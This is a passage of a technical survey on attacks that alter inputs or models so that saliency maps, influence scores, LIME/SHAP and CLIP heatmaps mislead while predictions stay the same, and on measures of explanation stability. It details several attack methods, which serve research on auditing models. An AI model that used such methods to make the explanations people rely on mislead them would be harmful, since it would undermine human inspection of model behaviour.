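Ghorbani and colleagues kept the L-infinity budget and the repeated signed-gradient steps of Kurakin and colleagues, but used the steps to increase $D$ instead of the loss. They also required the predicted class to stay the same, whereas earlier attacks were designed to change it.

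The search doesn't enforce this last condition at every step. It takes 300 steps, then picks the image whose explanation has changed most among those that still have the original label. In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) describe an ordinary attack as pushing an image across the decision boundary, and this one as sliding it along the boundary's contour. That picture is helpful, but the algorithm only rejects images that have crossed the boundary and doesn't make them follow it.

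Before comparing two maps, Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. Doubling every score then leaves the map unchanged, and the attack has to change how important some pixels are relative to others. They tried three objectives:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ features that were most important in the original map.
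- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by importance) as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has chosen.

For example, suppose four features have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With $k = 2$, the top-k attack is designed to reduce the combined score of the first two, which starts at 0.7. If the scores become 0.2, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.25, that total falls to 0.4 and the other two features become the most important.

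To follow the gradient of $D$, an attacker needs the derivative of the explanation. When the explanation is the input gradient, this is a second derivative of the score. A ReLU network's score is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in a summary of this work. The second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow, even though the explanation may change a lot just across the nearest edge.

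Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation, the softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$. Its slope rises gradually, from 0.27 at $z = -1$ to 0.5 at $z = 0$ and 0.73 at $z = 1$, whereas the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. They used the smooth network only to find the altered images, which also worked against the original ReLU network. Athalye and colleagues later used a similar substitution against thermometer encoding.

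### Two measures of similarity

Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps order all the features. It is 1 if the order is the same, near 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ features and no ties, and with $d_i$ the number of places by which feature $i$ moves,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most important features that are still among the top $k$ after the change. The two measures can differ on which of two changes is larger. If the second and third of five features swap places, the rank correlation is 0.9 but the top-2 overlap is 50%. If the first swaps with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the correlation is lower, at 0.8, but the top-2 overlap is 100%.

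### Results on photographs

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a compact image network, classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients computed from 100 points along the line, and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the pixels. As a baseline, they randomly moved each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$.

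Random changes alone, with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, reduced the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after to below 30% for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation much further. None of the attacks altered the predicted label, and the network's confidence barely changed.

The maps look more stable than the 30% figure suggests. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1,000 pixels are 2% of the total, so a map can lose most of them if its bright spots shift by a pixel or two. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues say that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, although small patches were sensitive. The shift in a map's centre of mass best matched the changes that people could see, and the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. Chang and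 Lipson describe a picture of a monarch butterfly in which the attack moved the emphasis from the pattern on the wings to green leaves in the background.

The targeted attack has no average score because someone has to choose a region for each image. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck while all three maps shifted to a cloud above it. This shows that the attack can redirect the maps, but not how often it would succeed with an arbitrary region.

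Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack. One likely reason is that they average the gradient over a long line, so a sharp turn in the gradient near the image affects only part of the average. They were also the most stable method on CIFAR-10, where the maps changed less than on ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller number of input values in CIFAR-10 images, which fits their analysis of how the gradient turns as the input moves. But the two experiments used different networks, so they do not isolate the effect of image size.

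### Explanations made of training images

Some explanations point to training examples instead of pixels. An influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had proposed for this purpose earlier in 2017, estimates how the loss on a test image $z_t$ would change if one training image $z_i$ counted slightly more during training:

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

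Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to those weights. Only the first factor depends on the test image, so Ghorbani and colleagues did not need a long search. They computed the gradient of the influence with respect to the test image and took a single signed step that reduced the influence of the three most influential training images.

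They tested this on an Inception v3 network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. They froze all but its last layer, which they trained on 1,000 flower pictures. The network's validation accuracy was 97.5%. On 200 test images, an attack with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 left on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images in the top 5. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas random changes with an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 reduced the rank correlation only to 0.8.

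In one case, the attack increased the network's confidence in its correct prediction that an image showed a sunflower. The most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, so someone using the influence scores to check the prediction would have found it hard to understand.

### A shift that the network ignores

The same year, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested explanations without searching for a harmful change. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the network so that the constant made no difference. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If every input becomes $x + m$, changing the bias from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift:

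$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every pair of matching inputs. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations of the networks' predictions should also match, and call this requirement input invariance.

A linear model with two inputs shows how gradient times input can fail. With weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0, the input (1, 1) gives an output of 2 − 1 = 1, and gradient times input gives scores of (2, −1). If every input is shifted by (1, 0) and the bias is changed to −2, each shifted input gives the same output as the original did. The example input becomes (2, 1), and its output is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The gradient is still (2, −1), but gradient times input now gives (4, −1), which doubles the first feature's score. The scores add up to 3 instead of 1 because gradient times input ignores the bias.

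In the main experiment, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for digits with values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. The table shows which methods gave the same maps for both. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score into shares and passes them backwards through the network. PatternAttribution is a related method that takes its reference point from the statistics of the data.

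| Method | Same map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | Yes |
| LRP | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, passed or failed together with the method it was averaging.

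The results for integrated gradients depend on what the baseline represents. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first encoding but a white image in the second, so the method compares the digit with a different image in each network. A black baseline uses the lowest pixel value in the data, so it shifts with the data. In the two-input example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives (4, −1) after the shift, but moving the baseline to (1, 0) along with the data restores (2, −1).

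This protection works only when the shift is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead, neither baseline cancelled it, and the pattern appeared in the maps. They then worked backwards from a picture they wanted to see. To make gradient times input produce a map $\hat{s}$ for a particular image $x$, the shift has to be

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla_x f(x)} - x$$

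where the division is separate for each pixel. In the two-input example, suppose the desired scores are (5, 5). The shift is then (5/2 − 1, 5/(−1) − 1) = (1.5, −6), which moves the input to (2.5, −5). Multiplying by the gradient gives (5, 5), and a bias of −9 keeps the output at 1. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map for a digit, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat showed up in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in those from PatternAttribution.

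An outsider who controls only the input cannot do this, because without the change in bias, the shifted input (2, 1) would raise the output from 1 to 3. In practice, the risk comes from whoever prepares the data or builds the network, and they may create it by accident through how they encode the pixels. The test still usefully complements the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, who acknowledge that two very different maps may each describe a fragile network correctly. In the shift experiment, the networks behave identically on matching inputs, so fragility in the network cannot explain the difference between the maps.

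The methods also rank differently on the two tests. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to change, but the method fails the shift test if the baseline stays fixed while the data move. The plain gradient was easier to change, but it passes the shift test because it depends only on the slope. Normalising the data first would undo a constant shift, although Kindermans and colleagues warn that it would not help with every transformation.

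### Attacks without access to the gradient

Later attacks on explanations became more precise. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that their explanation maps reproduced a chosen target map. In 2020, Xinyang Zhang and colleagues fooled both the classifier and the explanation. Other researchers altered the model instead of the input, so that LIME and SHAP produced misleading explanations of what the model relied on.

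*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the input attacks can change the map by an arbitrarily large amount. This cannot be literally true for the plain gradient of a fixed ReLU network. Such a network has a finite number of linear pieces, each with one gradient, so the difference between any two gradients is limited. The experiments support a narrower claim, that small input changes can rearrange a map enough to mislead a reader.

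Most of these attacks need the network's gradients, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced AttaXAI, which needs only the output scores and the explanation for each image it submits. Researchers had already made a black-box attack on explanations for tabular data, but Vitrack Tamam and colleagues believe theirs was the first for image classifiers. It takes the explanation $g$ of some other image as its target and lowers

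$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x_{\text{target}})\| + \beta\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\|$$

The first term makes the map resemble the target, and the second keeps the outputs the same. To find a direction without backpropagation, the algorithm adds different random noise to many copies of the current image, records the loss for each copy, and averages the noise vectors, weighted by their losses. This average tends to point in a direction that raises the loss, so the algorithm moves the image the opposite way.

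Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested VGG16 and Inception v3 on ImageNet, and VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100. The five explanation methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each combination of network, dataset and explanation method, they used 100 random pairs of images and allowed 50,000 queries per attack. No attack changed the predicted label, and in the published examples the new maps look almost identical to the targets. The plain gradient was the easiest to manipulate overall. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on VGG16 and MobileNet, but it was one of the two easiest on Inception v3.

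The attack's main weakness is that its loss has no term that keeps the altered image close to the original. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the explanation loss fell by about 25% to 34%, depending on the network and dataset, while the published measure of change to the image more than tripled for three of the four combinations. For Inception, the final value appears to be a misprint. An attacker who wants a small change may do better to stop early. The method also assumes a service that returns a full explanation for each of thousands of queries.

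Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the long search as well. Their attack takes one step and uses only predictions and explanations:

1. Find the class that the network considers second most likely for the image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. Choose the picture of a cat that the network classifies with the most confidence.
3. Compute its explanation and keep a fixed share of the features that count most strongly in favour of "cat".
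4. Blend those values into the dog picture with a small weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.06$, a value of 100 in the dog picture and 200 in the cat picture becomes 106.

They tested the attack on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. They measured the change in an explanation as the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the size of the original map. The table gives their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT and Shapley values, with $\alpha = 0.06$. The noise columns give results for a baseline that adds Gaussian noise instead of cat features.

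| Network | Share of features blended in | Change in explanation, attack | Change in explanation, noise | Change in confidence, attack | Change in confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 0.75% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 79.5% | 66.0% | 4.47% | 1.79% |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% | 0.76% | 0.12% |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 0.46% |
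| ViT-B16 | 40% | 144.3% | 82.1% | 4.26% | 0.91% |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that their method clearly outperforms noise, which is true for the transformer, where the method changed the explanation about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, however, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation more than the method did whenever the attack blended in 5% of the features or fewer, for every value of $\alpha$ they reported. Noise also affected the network's confidence less and left the image more similar to the original. Much of the change in the convolutional network's explanation therefore seems to come from sensitivity to any small change in the input, which Ghorbani and colleagues had already seen in their random baseline.

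### Heatmaps in vision-language models

Recent work extends these attacks to models that connect images with text. One such model, CLIP, turns images and captions into vectors and matches an image with the caption whose vector points in the most similar direction. Comparing each patch of the image with a word such as "bench" produces a heatmap that serves as an explanation. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) introduced X-Shift, which changes an image so that the heatmap moves to an unrelated area while CLIP's prediction remains "bench". X-Shift computes gradients through the model, as Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks did, so it does not extend the threat to models whose gradients are private, although Babadi and Karimipour call it a grey-box attack and say it needs no access to the model's parameters.

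They measured success by dividing the number of patches in the top group both before and after the attack by the number in it at either time. If 6 of the top 10 patches stay in the top 10, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. The second column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores for three versions of CLIP. The last column converts these scores into the approximate share of top patches that stayed in the top group.

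| Images | Overlap score | Top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

These shifts are moderate, though the claim that an attacker can manipulate the heatmaps arbitrarily suggests much larger ones. Perturbations made for one version of CLIP shifted another version's heatmaps less, with overlap scores between 0.59 and 0.86.

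To show that the predictions were stable, Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average in any of these tests. This is weak evidence, because their probabilities barely change even when the answer does. In a separate comparison, the fast gradient sign method changed CLIP's answer while changing the probabilities by at most 0.0014 to 0.0016. For the same comparison, they report directly that X-Shift, with a budget of 4/255, preserved the answer in both cases tested. The ordinary attacks, with a budget of 128/255, disturbed the heatmaps more in every case but also changed the answer.

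It is also unclear how much of the movement comes from the part of X-Shift that targets the heatmap. Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with some of its objectives removed, and say that the version without the heatmap objective barely altered the explanation. But in their table, this version moved the top patches most. Its overlap score was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack and 0.82 for the heatmap objective alone, and a lower score means a larger shift.

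## Measuring explanation stability and deciding what it shows (from 2018)

The attacks of 2017 showed that an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, but they did not provide a standard score for comparing explanation methods. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed one based on the principle that similar inputs should have similar explanations.

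### The local Lipschitz estimate

An explanation method is a function that turns an input $x$ into a list of scores $e(x)$, so it has a Lipschitz constant like any other function. A constant for the whole input space would be too strict a test, because nobody expects very different inputs to have the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore take the largest ratio within a small radius $\varepsilon$ of the input:

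$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

A lower value means a more stable explanation. Other researchers had already applied the same idea to a network's predictions to work out how far an attacker must move an input to change the label.

Suppose two inputs are 0.05 apart, and their explanations are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). The ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}}{0.05} \approx 11.3$$

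The most important feature is also now the second rather than the first. Another nearby input might give a higher ratio, so $\hat{L}$ is at least 11.3 here.

The ratio means little by itself. If a method multiplied all its scores by ten, the ratio would rise to 113, but the relative importance of the features would stay the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say there is no ideal value and use the ratio only to compare methods. Even those comparisons partly reflect the size of each method's scores.

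Categorical data need a different version, because there is no such thing as a tenth of a step from one type of criminal charge to another. For these data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare $x$ only with real examples from a finite sample $X$, such as the test set:

$$\tilde{L}_X(x) = \max_{\substack{x' \in X,\; x' \ne x \\ \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

This version needs no search, but it misses instability between the available examples and cannot score an example without close neighbours.

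### What the first measurements found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes. They could not compute derivatives for most of these methods, so they searched for the worst input within a radius of 0.1 using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. They allowed up to 200 explanations for each input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst case, so the lower limit should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable.

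They tested only LIME and SHAP on several standard tabular datasets from the UCI repository. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, so they left out the other methods, which need access to the inside of the model. In one example from a dataset of Boston house prices, two almost identical inputs had considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with mostly categorical features, they used the finite-sample version on about 600 test records.

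They tested all seven methods on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Adding Gaussian noise to a digit barely changed the probability of the predicted class but changed the explanations considerably, most of all those from LIME and occlusion. When they searched for the small input changes that altered the explanations most, every method was affected, and LIME was among the least stable. On images, LIME gives one score to each patch of similar pixels, so a change in one score changes a large block of the map.

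Searching was too slow to compute an average over ImageNet photographs, so the researchers tried only a few. In one case, a ResNet classifier gave a picture of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, but the plain gradient maps for the two looked very different. One example can't establish how often this happens.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that explanation methods that only query the model are less stable than those that use its gradients. Stability also depends on the model being explained. On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs.

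### Variation between runs on the same input

LIME draws random samples around the input, so it can return different explanations for the same input. This randomness can inflate the local Lipschitz estimate. If explanations from two runs on one input typically differ by 0.1, comparing two inputs 0.01 apart gives a ratio of about 10 even when the change in input has no effect on the explanation, and the ratio grows as the inputs get closer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report keeping the random samples fixed, so their results for LIME may reflect both random sampling and sensitivity to the input.

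Each kind of instability also occurs without the other. The plain gradient of a fixed network is always the same for the same image, so the attacks of 2017 could only have changed it through the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, kept the input fixed and ran LIME on it 100 times. They used a random forest trained on artificial data with eight features and six regions, where three of the features determined the label within each region. The three features that LIME ranked highest varied between runs.

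This does not always happen. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk score and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. For one newsgroup message, LIME consistently picked relevant words such as "crypto", while for another it picked uninformative ones.

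Agreement between runs also doesn't show that an explanation is right. In several regions of the artificial data, LIME ranked the features that divide the data into regions above the three that determine the label inside the region. For one input, drawing the samples ten times closer to it brought the correct features to the top. This suggests that LIME was describing too large an area, although the comparison assumes that the forest had learned the rules used to create the data.

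Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, studied this effect of distance. LIME gives each sample $x'$ a weight that falls with its distance from the input:

$$\text{weight} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x' - x\|^2}{k}\right)$$

A sample at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.02 when the kernel width $k$ is 1, and 0.67 when it is 10. With a wider kernel, more samples influence the linear fit, so the coefficients vary less from run to run, but a straight line fits a curved function less well over a larger area. Visani and colleagues measured both effects on a simple curve and found that stability rose with the kernel width while the quality of the fit fell. They suggest choosing the widest kernel that still gives an acceptable fit. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical, but a different seed could still give a different explanation.

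Earlier tests of repeated runs checked whether LIME selected the same features or gave them similar coefficients. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask instead how far down the ranking a reader can trust the order. They run the method many times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ depends on how much they overlap:

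$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(s), q(s))\,ds}{\int \max(p(s), q(s))\,ds}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that all differ from one another by at least a chosen distance. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9. (This $k$ is unrelated to LIME's kernel width.) For two normal distributions with the same spread, the distance reaches 0.9 when their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the method can reliably rank features that average 0.30 and 0.33, but not 0.30 and 0.32.

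Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, while LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's for 0% to 36%. On two datasets, SHAP's scores were nearly identical across runs.

This measure is computed without changing the input, so it cannot detect the problem that the 2017 attacks exploited. A plain gradient map with no tied scores is perfectly $k$-stable, even if an imperceptible change to the image would rearrange it.

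### Comparing explanations with the model's behaviour

The local Lipschitz estimate compares changes in the explanation only with changes in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the model processes nearby inputs in the same way. In their example, a small network gave the same label to an input and several nearby points, but its hidden activations for some of those points were closer to those typical of the other class. The model may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case the explanation should change too.

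They propose three measures, all restricted to nearby inputs with the same predicted label. Agarwal and colleagues include this restriction when they restate the 2018 estimate as well, but the original formula does not have it. Relative input stability is

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

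where the divisions inside the norms are separate for each feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the inputs are almost identical. Using relative changes makes methods with large and small scores easier to compare. Relative representation stability replaces the change in the input with the relative change in a hidden layer's activations. Relative output stability uses the change in the model's output scores before they become probabilities, so it also works when the hidden layers are inaccessible. For all three, despite their names, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

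The explanations from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), show the difference. The top of the fraction is now

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^2} \approx 4.06$$

Suppose the explanations for inputs (1, 1) and (1.05, 1) are 4.06 apart. The input ratio divides that distance by the distance between the inputs, 0.05, which gives about 81. The output ratio divides it by the distance between the model's output scores. If the scores moved by 2, the output ratio is only about 2.0, because the model's response changed as well. If they moved by 0.01, it is 406, which is a stronger reason to suspect the explanation method.

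Dividing by the original scores exaggerates changes in features whose scores started near zero. Almost all of the 4.06 comes from the second feature, because its score started at only 0.1. If it had started at 0.01, the same change of 0.4 would have counted as 40. If it had started at zero, the formula would be undefined. A change in a hidden layer is also imperfect evidence that the model's reasoning changed, since it may have no effect on later layers.

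Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on three tabular datasets, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad's averaged maps were the most stable on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks trained on these datasets, so the ranking may not hold for large image networks.

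Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, make two other corrections. Their score always lies between 0 and 1, while the Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit and so is hard to compare across datasets and models. They also create altered inputs that resemble the real data, because random changes to a table can produce impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A model's behaviour on such records is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

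Their score averages over nearby inputs instead of taking the maximum. This suits someone who wants to know how explanations behave on ordinary data. But if an explanation stays the same for 99 neighbours and reverses for one, the average barely changes. A search for the maximum would find that reversal, so it is the better choice for someone worried about an attacker.

Two measures from 2026 differ in which inputs they compare. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, studied systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. He accepted an altered input only if the predicted class stayed the same and the predicted probability of an attack changed by at most 0.05. He explained all the tree-based models with a version of SHAP designed for decision trees. The explanations were most stable for a random forest, while the most important features changed more often for XGBoost, which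 builds its trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. The explanation method was the same, so the model must affect how stable the explanations are.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, use a much looser condition. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of all pairs of inputs with the same label. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so it is 1 for explanations that point the same way and about 0.52 for the explanations (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). They applied the score to language models that judge whether a film review is positive.

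Two inputs with the same label may otherwise differ greatly. One reviewer may praise the acting and another the jokes, so a low score could come from two accurate explanations. Sakib and colleagues also tested paraphrases of the same review, which are closer to the original idea of a small change. Their score also includes noise from SHAP itself, as they acknowledge.

### Should a faithful explanation be stable?

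Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations should be stable because of how people use them. Someone who learns that income decided a loan application will probably assume that it would also decide a very similar one. If the explanation changes completely when the income rises by a few pounds, it gives the applicant no useful guidance about what to do. A stable local explanation could even replace the complex model in a small area, if it is accurate there.

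The opposing argument is that an explanation is supposed to describe the model, so if the model's behaviour changes sharply between two nearby inputs, a faithful explanation must change too. Ghorbani and colleagues had conceded this point, and Agarwal and colleagues based their measures on the same reasoning.

Consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers. Its output is 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). The plain gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Both are correct, because a small increase in $x_1$ alone would raise the output at the first point but not at the second, and the reverse is true for $x_2$. The Lipschitz ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the two points approach each other. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) give each number half of the output at both points. They are stable because they measure how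 the output built up from the baseline instead of what a small change would do now.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues criticise studies that treat a change in the explanation as proof that the explanation method is unreliable. Those studies usually require only that the predicted label stays the same, which Ju and colleagues consider a very weak sign that the model reaches its prediction in the same way. A model that chose between two labels at random would give the same label half the time.

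To show that a model's reasoning can change, the researchers needed evidence that did not come from an attribution method. They built a model in two parts. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second classifies the review using only those words, so the selection directly shows which words the prediction is based on. They then replaced some words with synonyms, searching for versions of each sentence that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When comparing selections, they counted a word and its synonym as the same. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version for which the model selected entirely different words, and with 20% replaced, 50.5% did.

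This shows that a model can keep its answer while relying on different evidence, but not how often that explains the instability of ordinary networks. The model tested had to select a few words and ignore the rest. In a ten-word sentence it would select about two, so replacing both leaves no overlap with the original selection. An ordinary network can use every word to some degree, and its reliance on each may shift more gradually.

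Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated much of this dispute. They describe an image classifier that uses both the object and background noise, where the relevant noise differs from one image to the next. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation of the single prediction, including the role of the noise. But a user who wants to learn about the objects in the pictures needs to know which features the model uses consistently around that prediction, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

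### An explanation that never changes

If an explanation method returns the same map for every input and every model, the map contains no information about any prediction, but it can still get perfect stability scores. Its local Lipschitz estimate is 0, the best possible value. The three relative measures are also 0, because the numerator of each is 0, and the average cosine similarity is 1. If all the scores in the map differ, it is also perfectly $k$-stable. Conti and colleagues themselves note that arbitrary but distinct constant scores can reach the maximum.

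With a very wide kernel, LIME gives all its samples nearly equal weight. The version that Visani and colleagues describe also draws those samples from the same distribution for every input, so it would give every input almost the same explanation.

The constant map weakens a simple version of the argument from use. It is the same throughout any neighbourhood but doesn't describe the model there, so it would not help an applicant or replace the model. An explanation must be accurate as well as stable to do either. The three relative measures also don't give a worse score to an explanation that varies too little, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies.

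The constant map supports the view that a faithful explanation must be able to change, but not every unstable explanation is faithful. A method that returns a new random map each time is extremely unstable and no more informative than the constant map. Anyone who defends an unstable map as faithful therefore needs evidence that the model's behaviour changed between the two inputs.

Such evidence is hard to get for large networks. A common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability falls. This should reveal a constant map, because the same features are unlikely to be the most important for every input. But Ju and colleagues found that the result depends on how one removes the features. They compared three attribution methods on film reviews. The method that deletes single words scored best when the test deleted words, and the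 method that replaces words with likely alternatives scored best when the test replaced them. The third scored best when they designed the test to match it.

Simple models avoid this problem because their correct explanations are known. In logistic regression, the log odds of a class are a sum of terms $w_i x_i$ plus a constant, so each term is exactly what that feature contributed. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) compared these terms with the scores from LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with values from other records. The table gives averages over 20 tabular datasets.

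| Measure | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz value (lower is more stable) | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| Rank correlation with the correct scores | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Cosine similarity to the correct scores | 0.702 | 0.598 | 0.646 |
| Euclidean similarity to the correct scores | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.394 |

LIME was by far the least stable method but came closest to the correct scores on two of the three measures of similarity, although its lead on one of them was negligible. (It is unclear which one, because the last two rows are labeled differently in two of the paper's tables.) Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy are orthogonal and that researchers should study them separately.

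The results show that a less stable method can be more accurate, but they are weaker evidence that stability and accuracy are unrelated. The researchers scaled each numerical feature to a standard deviation of 1 and then added noise with the same standard deviation, so a typical change to an input was as large as the typical difference between records. They also tried only three noisy copies of each input. When they scaled the data differently, SHAP came closest to the correct scores on all three measures.

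Logistic regression also shows why a Lipschitz value of zero is the wrong target. If a feature's weight is 2 and its value rises by 0.1, its correct score rises by 0.2, so the ratio of the change in score to the change in value is 2. An explanation that kept the score constant would be wrong even though it would be more stable than the correct one.

When a network's correct explanations are unknown, Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on more robust models, such as adversarially trained ones, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. If the explanation still changes sharply, the method is more likely to be the cause.

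## Curvature as a cause of unstable explanations (2017 to 2019)

When a gradient map changes sharply, the cause may lie in the shape of the network's function instead of the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues took this view in 2017 and supported it with an analysis of the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the score $S$. Each entry of $H$ is the rate at which one entry of the input gradient changes as one input value increases. A small input change $\delta$ therefore changes the gradient map by approximately

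$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

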